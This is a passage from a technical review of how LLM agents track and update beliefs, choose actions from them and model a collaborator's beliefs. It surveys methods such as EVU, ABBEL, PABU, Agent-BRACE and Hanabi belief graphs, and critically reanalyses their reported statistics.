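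E_t ~ π(· | B_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here π is the language model, B_{t−1} the previous belief summary, a_{t−1} the last action and o_t the new observation. The model therefore already has the observation when it writes the estimate E_t. The prompt follows the same order, showing the observation and then asking what the agent expected to see. A robot looking at an empty counter could write that it had thought the mug might be gone, and the verification step would then detect nothing unexpected.

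The probe results give some reason to suspect such hindsight. When Wang and colleagues ran EVU on the neglect cases, the True Belief Value began to rise at the estimate stage, before the model had written any verification. A prediction made from a false belief should have been false too. Verification then pushed the value above zero, and the update produced the largest rise. A designer who wants a real prediction can ask for it in a separate call before the observation arrives, which adds one call per step.

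Wang and colleagues tested EVU on ALFWorld, VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. Adding EVU to prompts for DeepSeek V3.2 raised success rates by 3.28 percentage points on average. Training small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, to write the three parts raised success rates by 10.37 points. Comparing the two gains does not isolate the effect of training, because the prompted model was far larger and the small models often started from low scores. One small model went from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks.

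With prompting, agents that had previously chosen actions without reasoning gained about 5.7 points, while ReAct agents, which already reasoned at every step, gained about 1.9. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the ReAct agent improved from 55.7% to 56.4%, which is one extra success in 140 tasks. Some of EVU's benefit may therefore come from getting the model to reason at all.

More reasoning is not enough to correct a false belief, because an agent that reviews its reasoning without comparing it with an observation can repeat the same belief. Wang and colleagues compared EVU with an agent that reflected several times before acting, using DeepSeek V3.2 on ALFWorld. EVU succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with 138.0 reasoning tokens, and repeated reflection succeeded on 46.3% with 153.3. The difference is only a handful of tasks, but repeated reflection also scored slightly below plain ReAct's 47.6% on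 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks.

With a three-billion-parameter model, EVU also used about 26% fewer tokens per task than ReAct, averaging 892.9 instead of 1,213.3. The model's output at each turn was longer, but its input was much shorter because the summary replaced the transcript. The agent also needed fewer turns, 18.2 instead of 20.4.

### Training a model to keep compact beliefs

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) measured how much an agent's success drops when a summary replaces its full history. ABBEL calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model writes a new belief state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. In the second, it chooses an action using only the task instructions and the new belief state.

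Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 were tested without additional training in five text tasks that involve no body, such as Wordle and Twenty Questions. When the models worked from belief states instead of the full history, success rates fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. Some belief states omitted facts. Others contained faulty reasoning, such as the assumption that a secret code could not repeat a character, or described events that had never happened. The models corrected these errors when later observations contradicted them, but only after wasting turns. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

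After 20 steps, the belief states were between 21% and 52% as long as the full history, depending on the model. But in Twenty Questions, Gemini copied every answer it had received into its belief state, so the belief state grew longer than the history it was supposed to replace.

Training on task success alone gives a model little guidance about its beliefs, because if the robot fails to deliver the mug after 30 updates, there is no way to tell from the failure which update was wrong. Lidayan and colleagues therefore grade the updates themselves. During training, the model writes more than one belief state from the same inputs, a grading program scores each, and training favours the better ones. If a belief state scores low enough, the program stops grading the rest of that run so that it does not penalize later updates for an earlier error.

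Grading is simplest when a program can work out the correct belief. One test of ABBEL was a game of guessing a three-character code, in which a program can list the characters still possible at each position. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ABBEL averaged 10.8 wrong guesses when trained on game results alone and 9.0 when trained with grading as well. A model trained with the full history averaged 9.7. The graded agent's longest prompt and response totaled about 800 tokens, compared with about 2,050 for the full-history agent.

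For tasks with no such answer key, they graded a belief state by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it, given the previous belief state and action. The empty counter is easy to reconstruct if the robot writes "kitchen counter searched, no mug", but not if its record still reads "mug: kitchen". In a programming task where the agent had to question a simulated user, this grading raised the share of tests passed from 45.5% to 47.9%, closing a little over a third of the gap to the 51.9% achieved with the full history. But the method rewards keeping information more than drawing the right conclusion, so a robot that noted the empty counter but left "mug: kitchen" in place could still earn a good grade.

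Lidayan and colleagues also penalised the longest belief state in a run for every token above a set limit. In a task that required answering several questions by searching a database, the penalty more than halved the length of the longest belief states with little effect on accuracy.

#### Recording progress in PABU

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), short for progress-aware belief update, avoids rewriting a summary at every step. Its belief state consists of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. In the mug example, the stage might be "find the mug", the tried action "search the kitchen counter" and the saved observation "the partner is tidying the bedroom". In a single model call at each step, the agent decides whether to save the latest observation, names the current stage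 and chooses an action.

The training data come from successful runs. A language model marks the actions that were essential to success and the observations needed later, and describes the stage that each essential action completes. When the original agent did something unhelpful, the training example replaces that action with the next essential one.

Across eight environments in the AgentGym benchmark, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same runs. Jiang and colleagues report this as a 23.9% improvement, which is relative to the earlier score; the absolute gain is 15.6 percentage points. PABU took 9.5 steps on average, while another earlier agent, AgentEvol, took 13.0. On ALFWorld, PABU completed slightly fewer tasks than AgentEvol (86.5% against 88.0%) but took fewer steps.

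A further experiment on ALFWorld, using a one-billion-parameter model, separates the belief state from the other changes:

| What the model learned from | Tasks completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, original actions | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Full history, unhelpful actions removed | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Full history, unhelpful actions replaced | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| PABU's belief state, unhelpful actions replaced | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

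Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the compact belief state for the remaining 5.5. The belief state's clearer benefit was halving the number of tokens the model had to read.

PABU's way of saving observations also protects only weakly against false beliefs. The model decides whether a new observation is worth keeping, but not whether it makes an old one false. If the robot has saved "mug on the kitchen counter" and later saves "kitchen counter empty", it may keep both entries, and the model then has to work out which is current each time it acts.

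#### Updating degrees of certainty in Agent-BRACE

Singh and colleagues' Agent-BRACE attaches one of seven certainty labels to each claim, so it can weaken a belief without deleting it. If a robot assigns a 60% chance to the mug being in the kitchen and a 40% chance to it being in the bedroom, it might label both claims "possible". If it then searches the kitchen without finding the mug, the chances become about 23% and 77%, so the labels should change to "doubtful" and "probable".

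The belief model, which writes the claims, first learns the format from examples written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for updates that follow logically from the previous claims and the new observation, for claims that match the true state of the game, for using the full range of labels, and for eventual success. Another language model judges the first two. This kind of training needs a simulator that can reveal the true state, so it can't be done in a real kitchen.

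When Singh and colleagues froze the belief model and trained only the model that chooses actions, average success on their three text games fell from 72.8% to 51.3% with a three-billion-parameter model, and from 79.3% to 56.7% with a four-billion-parameter one. Reducing the labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered success to 68.3% and 65.3%. Removing the rewards for accurate beliefs had a less consistent effect, lowering success by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 18.5 for the larger one.

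Singh and colleagues also trained PABU on the same game as Agent-BRACE and tested both on games that were not used in training. With the four-billion-parameter model, PABU completed 82.2% of tasks in the training game but only 32.5% in the cooking game, where Agent-BRACE completed 69.0%. The way PABU tracks progress seems to depend on new tasks having stages like those in its training data. On ALFWorld, Agent-BRACE completed 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9% for a model trained to choose actions directly, but it took an average of 39.1 steps, compared with 19.1 for the other model.

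The labels themselves were not very accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to about 0.28 by step 14, so the labels improved as evidence came in. Both figures are still worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by giving every claim a probability of 50%, although Singh and colleagues describe the result as well below the 0.25 expected by chance. The conversion may partly explain the poor scores, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. If the robot labels "the mug is in the bedroom" as "unknown" and the mug is there, it gets the same penalty as if it had ruled the bedroom out.

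### Calculating beliefs outside the model

In *Belief-State Engine*, a program updates the beliefs instead of the language model, applying Bayes' rule to its stored probabilities after each action and observation. It then gives the language model a table of states and probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model chooses an action, and the next call starts afresh.

The language model receives only the table of probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. If the robot searches the kitchen and the hall, the probabilities may come out the same in either order. A language model might respond differently to the two transcripts, but here it gets the same prompt in both cases. The paper proves that the combined system then acts on the belief state alone, as decision theory requires of an optimal agent. The proof does not guarantee that the language model chooses well,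 and it no longer applies if the model also receives the history.

The main experiment uses a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses one point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two matching reports, the probability of being right rises to about 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one report.

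With GPT-4o choosing the actions, the agent with the engine listened again an average of 1.45 times after the first report and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%). Two other agents, one that saw only the latest report and one that kept its beliefs in ordinary language, each opened a door immediately and chose the safe one in 32 episodes (80%). The average discounted return was 3.06 points with the engine and −12.00 for each of the other agents.

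This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for the returns overlap, and when the researchers reran the engine's standard configuration on 25 episodes, it succeeded in only 84% of them and averaged −9.23 points. The agent with written beliefs was also a weak baseline. Its recorded belief never moved from fifty-fifty, the score the researchers also gave any summary they could not convert into probabilities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might listen again without being given the probabilities.

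The engine showed no clear advantage on a larger task with 64 states, which involved planning attacks on a simulated computer network. Its average return was −2.80, compared with −5.40 for the agent that saw only the latest observation and +7.87 for the agent with written beliefs, and the confidence intervals again overlapped heavily. The abstract also describes six rival methods, ten tests with parts changed and a replication on an open model, but the researchers ran only two of the rivals, three of the tests and no replication.

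Neither task shows whether the engine can track changes that the agent didn't cause, such as the partner moving things in the mug example. The tiger stays put until the agent opens a door, and the program for the network task assumed that nothing changed at all. Removing the step that predicts how the state may have changed therefore made little difference in either task.

The engine also needs correct probabilities for every change and every observation in advance. It can catch one kind of mistake in them, because it flags any observation to which its model assigns zero probability. If the model rules out the mug leaving the kitchen and the robot then finds it in the bedroom, the engine would report an error for a person to investigate. It would not report an error if the robot saw no mug in the kitchen and the model allowed for the robot missing it.

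*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* tests a looser arrangement in household tasks and other simulated worlds. The language model keeps its history but can query a program that ranks an object's possible locations by probability. If the agent searches a place without finding the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This update suits ALFWorld, where a search never misses an object and nobody else moves it. A real robot that misses a mug in 20% of searches could wrongly rule out the kitchen after one search.

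Access to these beliefs helped most when the task was hard for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already completed most tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without help, so the beliefs made it only slightly faster there. It improved substantially in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Two smaller models consistently benefited more from the program's beliefs than from a version that remembered past observations but didn't estimate anything about objects the agent had not yet seen.

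The program had an unfair advantage, because its starting probabilities came from the game's own rules about where objects can appear. A household robot would have to learn such rules from experience. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had placed in a garbage can. Without the program, it used up its steps searching shelves, cabinets and other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the program, whose list left those places out, Sonnet eventually found the egg.

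In a further test, the researchers gave both versions of the agent the same list of possible places, some much likelier than others. They showed one version the probabilities, but hid them from the other and shuffled its list. Both had similar success rates, but the version that saw the probabilities finished its tasks sooner. The probabilities mainly helped the agent decide where to look first.

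### Choosing an update method

The choice depends mostly on whether the designer knows the rules of the agent's world, and whether the agent can practise in a simulator.

| Method | When it suits | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model | The model is capable and the designer cannot retrain it | A prompt that asks for expectation, observation and revised belief | The model may ignore evidence or leave facts out of its summary |
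| Train the model | The model is small and will do many similar tasks | A simulator or successful example runs, and preferably a way to grade beliefs | What it learns may not carry over to new kinds of task |
| Calculate outside the model | The possible states are few and their rules are known | Probabilities for changes and observations | A wrong model of the world gives wrong beliefs |

For most new agents, prompting is the sensible place to start because it is easy to try and change. The designer should keep the full history in the prompt at first and remove it only if tests show that the agent does as well without it. Lidayan and colleagues found that untrained models did much worse when they relied on their own summaries. A strong model on short tasks may gain little accuracy from any of these methods, and a written record is then worth keeping only if it lowers costs or is useful for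 people to inspect.

Training makes more sense when a small model has to run on the robot. Where the designer can check the model's beliefs, training should reward accurate beliefs as well as completed tasks. The test set should include tasks that differ from those used in training.

A program is the best choice for the parts of the record that follow simple rules, even if a language model handles everything else. In the mug example, the program could track which room each object is in, using estimates of how often the camera misses a mug and how often the partner moves one. These estimates can be rough, as long as the probability that the partner has moved the mug stays above zero. The language model could store the rest as sentences, such as "the partner wants the mug for tea", and query the program to find out where to look.

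## Making actions follow from beliefs and desires

After the robot searches the kitchen, its record gives the mug a 77% chance of being in the bedroom and a 23% chance of still being in the kitchen, and still lists a mug on the dining table as its desire. A language model given this record can still send the robot to the living room, because the record does not determine which action the model picks. The designer has to supply a way to derive a short set of sensible actions from the record and make sure the model picks one of them.

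### From desires to gaps to actions

Comparing a desire with the agent's current beliefs produces a list of gaps. *Beyond Memory* distinguishes two kinds. An achievement gap is a difference between the believed state of the world and the goal, such as the mug not being on the dining table. An epistemic gap is a fact the agent lacks or cannot yet support, such as which room the mug is in.

The robot can find actions that would help by working backwards from the goal:

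1. The mug has to be on the dining table, and the robot believes it is not.
2. To put the mug there, the robot has to be holding it, but its gripper is holding the tray.
3. To pick the mug up, the robot has to be next to it.
4. To get next to the mug, the robot has to know which room it is in, and it does not.

The chain ends at actions the robot can take now. Putting the tray down frees the gripper. Searching the bedroom, searching the kitchen again or asking the partner could each reveal where the mug is. Driving to the living room closes no gap, so the robot never considers it. This process works only if the beliefs are correct. If the robot sees a jar on the dining table through its camera and mistakes it for the mug, the record shows no gap and the robot stops work.

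A simple way to choose between the two searches is to divide each one's chance of success by the time it takes. Searching the kitchen again has an 18% chance of finding the mug and takes one minute. Searching the bedroom has a 62% chance but takes three minutes including the drive, or about 21% per minute, so the robot should go there. If the bedroom search took four minutes, the figure would drop to about 15% per minute and the robot should search the kitchen first. This rule ignores the drive back, which gives the robot a little more reason to search the kitchen before leaving. Asking the partner might be better than either search, but it would interrupt them.

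An agent can also ask a language model to predict the result of each candidate action and then choose the action with the best predicted result. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in games with several players and found that it helped mainly when the model had accurate information about what the other players would do. Otherwise, considering more candidates raised the predicted gain but not the actual one. This is to be expected, because the highest of several unreliable estimates is often the most overoptimistic. In the house, the model would predict certain success for "fetch the mug from the bedroom" only if it failed to account for the partner, who may already be carrying the mug to the table.

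The robot also has to decide how far ahead to plan using guesses about what it hasn't observed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared conservative agents, which planned only over what they had observed, with aggressive agents, which filled in the unknowns and planned all the way to the goal. The agents looked for a coin in a nine-room building or moved objects in a simplified ALFWorld. Both kinds solved similar shares of the problems. When the aggressive agents received accurate statistics about the building's layout, they needed about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative agents, but more of their actions failed. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and far more of their actions failed.

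Some of the aggressive agents wrote a formal description of the world for an ordinary planning program to solve. They treated the statistics almost as facts, so they could write a connection that held 83% of the time into the description as simply true. Huang and colleagues gave them only accurate statistics, so the experiment does not measure the effect of wrong ones. The robot could lose uncertainty in the same way when it turns its record into a plan, so that "The mug is in the bedroom (probable)" becomes "go to the bedroom and pick up the mug". A plan should therefore list the beliefs it relies on, so that the robot can recognize discoveries that would invalidate it.

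### When to drop an intention

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may give up a goal. In the basic case, the agent keeps the goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. When the robot finds the kitchen counter empty, it has neither belief, so it drops the plan of fetching the mug from the kitchen but keeps the goal of getting the mug to the table. The definition does not specify how often the robot should stop to check whether the conditions hold.

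Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied that question by experiment. They used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette had described the year before in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Holes appear on the grid, and the agent scores by reaching them before they vanish. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Scores also depended on how much the agent could see and how reliably its actions worked.

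In the mug example, suppose the drive to the bedroom takes ten steps and there is a 10% chance that the partner removes the mug on the way. If that happens, a bold robot wastes the second half of the drive on average, so it loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 steps per trip. A cautious robot that notices the change at once saves that half step but has to reconsider ten times. It gains only if each reconsideration takes less than a twentieth of a step, and a call to a large language model may well take longer than a whole step. The cautious robot also can't see the mug from the corridor, so it would reconsider ten times without finding out whether the mug was still there.

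This suggests reconsidering a plan only when new evidence bears on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a simulated kitchen. The agent estimates which job its partner is doing, such as chopping or washing up. When the partner does something improbable for that job, the agent interrupts its own work and makes a new plan, but only if the estimate had been stable and confident and the agent had not just interrupted itself. It checks whether an action is improbable before updating the estimate, because the updated estimate might already explain the action.

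In one kitchen layout, with partners who preferred plating and washing, the selective agent replanned twice per game and averaged 1,533 points. Replanning every ten steps averaged 1,490 points with 43 replans, and replanning whenever the partner finished a job or picked up a relevant item averaged 1,510 points with 169 replans. Scores varied too much from game to game to show which method scored best, but the selective agent made far fewer model calls. It can also miss times when it should replan. With partners who preferred cooking, it scored 337 points, compared with 515 for replanning every ten steps.

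If replanning were free, would an agent have any reason to stick to a plan? Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a mathematical answer. In this model, repairing the old plan beats making a new one when:

(C_new − C_repair) − L + σ × (D_new − D_repair) > 0

C is the effort of producing each plan, L is how much worse the repaired plan is, D is how many actions each option changes, and σ is the burden each change places on other people. When planning takes no effort, the first term disappears, and only the last term can favour the old plan. A robot working alone should then always take the better plan. A robot that has told its partner "I'll get the mug" has some reason to get it, even if it finds a slightly quicker division of labour on the way. This follows from the assumptions, and Tewari did not test it with people.

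### Models that know better than they act

Putting a plan in the prompt does not ensure that a model follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then act with it in view. On ALFWorld, the agents carried out all the steps in the declared order in only 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model. The share was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and close to zero for plans of eight to ten. Some of these departures may have been sensible. For example, a robot that finds the mug it is looking for early should skip the remaining searches, but the check would count that as breaking the plan.

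Oota and colleagues then had a program control the order of execution, so the model had to keep to the type of plan it had chosen. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The ALFWorld figure overstates the value of enforcement because the type of plan that worked best there gives the agent more attempts. It generates several candidate plans, runs each one and keeps the most promising result, which a household robot can't do because it can't return the world to the same starting state for each plan.

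Goel and colleagues measured the same problem for beliefs about a partner. Their "belief-action gap" is the share of decisions in which the agent correctly identifies the partner's job but still chooses or continues work that does not complement it. In the open layout, their agent and an earlier one, ProAgent, identified the job correctly about equally often (79% and 78% of the time), but the belief-action gap was 20% for their agent and 41% for ProAgent.

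They also tested two uses of the same belief separately, as text in the agent's prompt and as a trigger for replanning. With partners who preferred plating and washing, an agent that used the belief only as text averaged 1,190 points, and one that used it only as a trigger averaged 1,405. An agent that did both averaged 1,533, and one that did neither averaged 1,080. The trigger-only agent outscored the text-only agent in seven of the nine combinations of layout and partner, tied in one and scored lower in one. Individual comparisons are weak, however, because even if the 20 games behind each average were independent, the difference between 1,405 and 1,190 is only about one and a half times its standard error. In the layout that required the closest cooperation, every version scored below 20.

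Models can also be swayed by advice they recognise as bad. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents rated advised actions from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). They rated malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54, yet both kinds could sway their actions. Asking a model to rate each candidate action before it acts may therefore bring out a judgement it already has, but the designer still has to connect that judgement to the choice of action.

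### Text, advice and binding lists in Hanabi

Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, compared three ways of making that connection in Hanabi. Players in this card game build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and playing a card out of order costs the team a life. A belief graph recorded what each player knew about the cards. It reached the model in one of these forms:

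- as text in the prompt;
- as a binding shortlist, in which a planning program worked out the consequences of possible actions and ranked three of them, and the model had to choose one;
- as advice, in which the model saw the same shortlist but could choose any legal action.

Five of the six test situations needed only beliefs about what a partner knows, and the strongest model solved these regardless of which graph it had. The sixth needed a second-order belief. A partner, Alice, gives a hint about the player's green card, which normally means "play this". But the green stack has only reached 1 and the card is probably the 3, so the player has to consider what Alice thinks the player knows, and wait. The table shows how often each model got the sixth situation right, with the number of trials in brackets.

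| Form of the graph | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 20% (about 5) | 80% (20) | 100% (20) |
| Advice | 95% (20) | 100% (20) | 10% (20) |
| Binding shortlist | 100% (about 5) | not reported | 100% (20) |

#### The binding shortlist

Sun and colleagues' headline result is a rise from 20% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report it with p < 0.001, but that p-value belongs to a different comparison, between the ranked shortlist (100%) and a random one (67%) across all six situations. It means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand experiments. The evidence for the rise from 20% to 100% is weaker. Dividing the total number of trials by the number of situations and conditions gives about five trials for each combination, and five successes out of five against one out of five gives p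 ≈ 0.048 on Fisher's exact test, the test they used.

The random shortlist was meant to show that the ranking mattered, not just the shorter list. It scored 0% on the second-order task and must have failed in some situations that the model otherwise always solved. This is probably because a random list sometimes omits the correct action, which makes success impossible. The experiment also did not test the planning program taking its own top choice without Gemini. That would probably have scored 100% too, so the result shows that the planning program solved the problem and that Gemini did not make its results worse.

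Even a binding list does not guarantee that much. Its three options could include the wrong one, and Qwen3 235B, run without step-by-step reasoning, scored 0% on this task with every form of the graph. Sun and colleagues also report that the shortlist raised Llama's score over all six situations from 86.7% to 96.7%, mainly by improving its performance on the second-order task. The percentages imply 30 trials per score, which gives a p-value of about 0.35 for the difference. Attributing the gain mainly to the second-order task also conflicts with the table, where Llama already scored 100% on that task without the shortlist.

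#### The graph as text

The results for the weaker Gemini model are firmer evidence. It scored 80% with the correct graph and 10% with none. With the reported 20 trials, that is 16 successes against 2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It scored 12.5% with an outdated graph and 4.2% with a false one, which is impossible with 20 trials because they allow only multiples of 5%. Those two scores fit 3 and 1 successes out of 24. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

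How the model used the graph is less clear. The text contained the instruction "Do not play card 3", which the model may have obeyed without reasoning about Alice. This would also help explain why the weaker Gemini did so much better than the stronger one with a graph as text.

Sun and colleagues gave Llama a misleading graph to test whether the model would rely on it. Llama was right in 10 of 10 trials with a correct graph, 6 of 10 with no graph and 4 of 10 with the misleading one. They conclude that a wrong graph is worse than no graph and cite p = 0.011, but that value fits the comparison between the misleading graph and the correct one. Between the misleading graph and no graph, p is about 0.66, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the benefit of the correct graph over no graph has a p of about 0.09. A misleading graph may well do harm, but these 30 trials do not establish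 it.

#### Advice that the model can override

Llama rejected the correct advice in 18 of 20 trials, which is the most striking result and statistically among the most secure. It typically wrote that waiting "might" be right, then played the card because Alice had hinted at it. The two Gemini models together followed the same advice in 39 of 40 trials, so for Gemini 2.5 Flash, advice worked about as well as a binding list.

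Sun and colleagues suggest that models override advice when they are only partly competent at a task, and that model families differ because of training in how far to defer to tools. Neither explanation has much support yet. Llama was competent enough at the task, since it was right every time when it had the graph as text. The comparison between families covers only one Llama model and two Gemini models. Presenting the answer as a scored list of options seems to have changed how Llama treated it.

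Rewording the advice produced only hints of an effect. With a short generic explanation, Llama overrode the list in 4 of 5 trials. Widening the gaps between the scores made no difference, and marking the wrong action as "not recommended" led Llama to choose wrongly in all five trials. A fuller explanation of why waiting was correct reduced overrides to 2 of 5, but the difference from the generic version was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). The researchers also tried switching automatically between binding and advisory lists according to the planner's confidence. This did worse than using either type of list throughout, because it switched to advice on the task where Llama rejected it.

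#### Whole games

The graph had a modest effect over whole games. Over ten games each, Llama averaged 3.4 points out of 25 without the graph and 4.5 with it (p = 0.16). Games with the graph also lasted longer, 36.7 turns instead of 22.8, which suggests fewer reckless plays. In five games per condition with Gemini Flash, adding either the graph or the planner alone halved the score from 1.2 to 0.6, while adding both left it at 1.2. Agreeing in advance what hints should mean produced the highest average, 6.4 points against 2.8 for the baseline, but over only five games. A related version that also tracked the partner's knowledge averaged 3.9 over twelve games.

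A further test suggests that a graph in the prompt helps mainly by collecting information that the model would otherwise have to find. When the facts about discarded cards were scattered over 15 turns of history, models were right in 100% of trials with the graph and 70% without it. When a summary already listed those facts, the scores were 100% with the graph and 90% without it.

In a larger study, mainly the stronger models benefited from reading such information. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in full games of Hanabi, adding a list of what each card could still be, general advice on strategy and instructions to calculate probabilities. The stronger models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, mostly improved, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gaining about 2.7 points out of 25. All but one of the other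 models got worse, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points.

Telling a model how to use information may matter as much as providing it. In a side experiment on one five-player deal, Ramesh and colleagues found that Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 points with a prompt that listed the possible cards and 15.4 without the list. It averaged 16.1 with their own prompt, which included the list and told the model to calculate with it. These differences are small given only ten games per prompt, but they fit the pattern in Overcooked, where a belief helped more when it triggered replanning than when the model just read it.

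### Choosing how to attach the record

A builder can start by writing the record as text, which takes little work and puts scattered facts in one place. The model may not use the record, so the builder should test this by changing one entry, such as the mug's location from "bedroom" to "kitchen", and seeing whether the chosen action changes. If it doesn't, making the record more accurate won't help.

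Advice suits cases where the program can suggest good actions but the model may know something the program doesn't, such as that the partner has just said they need the bedroom to themselves. Whether a given model takes good advice should be measured, since Llama's result shows that a guess could be badly wrong. The test should also include wrong advice, because a model that accepts all advice offers no protection against a faulty planner. All the models Sun and colleagues used date from 2024 or 2025, so their override rates are weak evidence about current models.

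Restricting the model to a program's list of actions makes sense where the program can reliably work out the right one. Hanabi suits this approach because the deck is known, each turn allows only a few moves, and play can pause while the program calculates. A household robot has none of these advantages. If its program assumes that mugs never move, the list might be "search the counter again, search the cupboards, search the sink", and a model restricted to that list could not find a mug that had been moved elsewhere. A robot's list should therefore include a way to gather more information, such as asking the partner, and a way to report that none of the options fits. The builder should also test the program's first choice without the language model, to find out whether the model improves the results.

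Results from ALFWorld and Overcooked, where agents move about and handle objects, give some support to the card game's broad lesson that a belief has more effect when it controls a decision than when it is only included in a prompt. Both are still simulations with a fixed set of actions. The size of the effect in Hanabi probably will not carry over, because it comes from a handful of trials of one situation in which the planning program already had the answer. For the mug, a reasonable design limits the program to ruling out actions that close no gap and interrupting the drive when new evidence contradicts the plan, while the model chooses among the remaining searches and questions.

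## Modelling what a collaborator believes

In the mug example, the partner moved the mug and knows where it is, so the robot can avoid a search by considering what its partner knows. To do this, it needs a partner model, the part of its record that covers what a collaborator perceives, believes, wants and is doing. The robot can observe only what the partner says and does, and has to infer the rest.

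The partner model also needs a starting point. Cuzzolin proposes that an agent with no evidence about someone should simulate them using its own thinking. This is sensible for how the partner reasons, but not for the facts they reason from. If the robot moved the mug from the kitchen to the bedroom while its partner was out, the partner model should still start with "my partner believes the mug is in the kitchen".

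### Building the model from messages

MindForge agents build their partner models from chat in Minecraft. When a message arrives, the agent makes two calls to its language model:

1. The model reads the conversation and the stored beliefs about the sender, and writes an updated set.
2. The model reads the updated set and the conversation again, and describes the situation from the sender's side: what they understand, what they know and what they probably need.

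The agent then writes its reply with both results in the prompt. It keeps the updated beliefs for later episodes but uses the description only for the current reply. If the partner writes "I've checked the counter and the mug's gone", the first call might store "partner believed the mug was on the counter; partner has now searched there". The second might add that the partner doesn't know the robot moved the mug and needs to be told.

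Neither prompt asks the model to judge whether the partner's beliefs are true or to note which message each belief came from. One of the paper's examples shows why this is risky.

#### A false belief recorded as knowledge

Lică and colleagues print a conversation in which an expert agent, run by GPT-4, helps a weaker agent mine one wood log. The expert's first answer is sound. The expert points out nearby dark oak logs and supplies a command for mining one, without mentioning tools. The weaker agent replies that it cannot find a tree in the dark, and that it has no wooden axe and may need to craft one first.

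The paper's sample of perspective-taking appears to come from this point in the conversation. In it, the expert writes that the weak agent "knows that a wooden axe is necessary for mining logs". The axe is not necessary, because a Minecraft player can break a log with bare hands. The expert then sends a recipe for the axe, and the weak agent thanks it. The recipe turns a log into planks, some of the planks into sticks, and planks and sticks into an axe. The weak agent has no log, and by the expert's account it would need the axe to get one.

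GPT-4, the expert, started with usable advice but ended up basing its plan on its partner's mistaken belief that an axe was necessary. One transcript is not enough to establish that the word "knows" caused the bad advice, since GPT-4 might have sent the recipe anyway after its partner brought up the axe. But people can only know things that are true, so any later prompt that includes "Weak knows that an axe is necessary" also implies that an axe is necessary.

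A partner's beliefs should therefore be stored apart from the agent's own, with the holder named in each entry, as CoBel-World's BEL operator requires. The expert's record would then read:

- own belief: a log can be mined by hand; source: general knowledge of the game;
- partner's belief: mining a log takes an axe; source: partner's second message.

Because the two entries contradict each other, the expert can infer that one of them is wrong and that the axe needs discussing before anybody makes one. The partner will sometimes be right, so a robot that believes the mug is in the kitchen and hears that it is in the bedroom should keep both entries until it has reason to prefer one.

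#### What the ablations can show

To find out whether the second call helps, Lică and colleagues removed it and had a weak agent collect a block of dirt with an expert's advice. They report percentages of 24 trials, which correspond to about these counts:

| Rounds of conversation | With perspective-taking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| 1 | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| 2 | 15 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
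| 3 | 16 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

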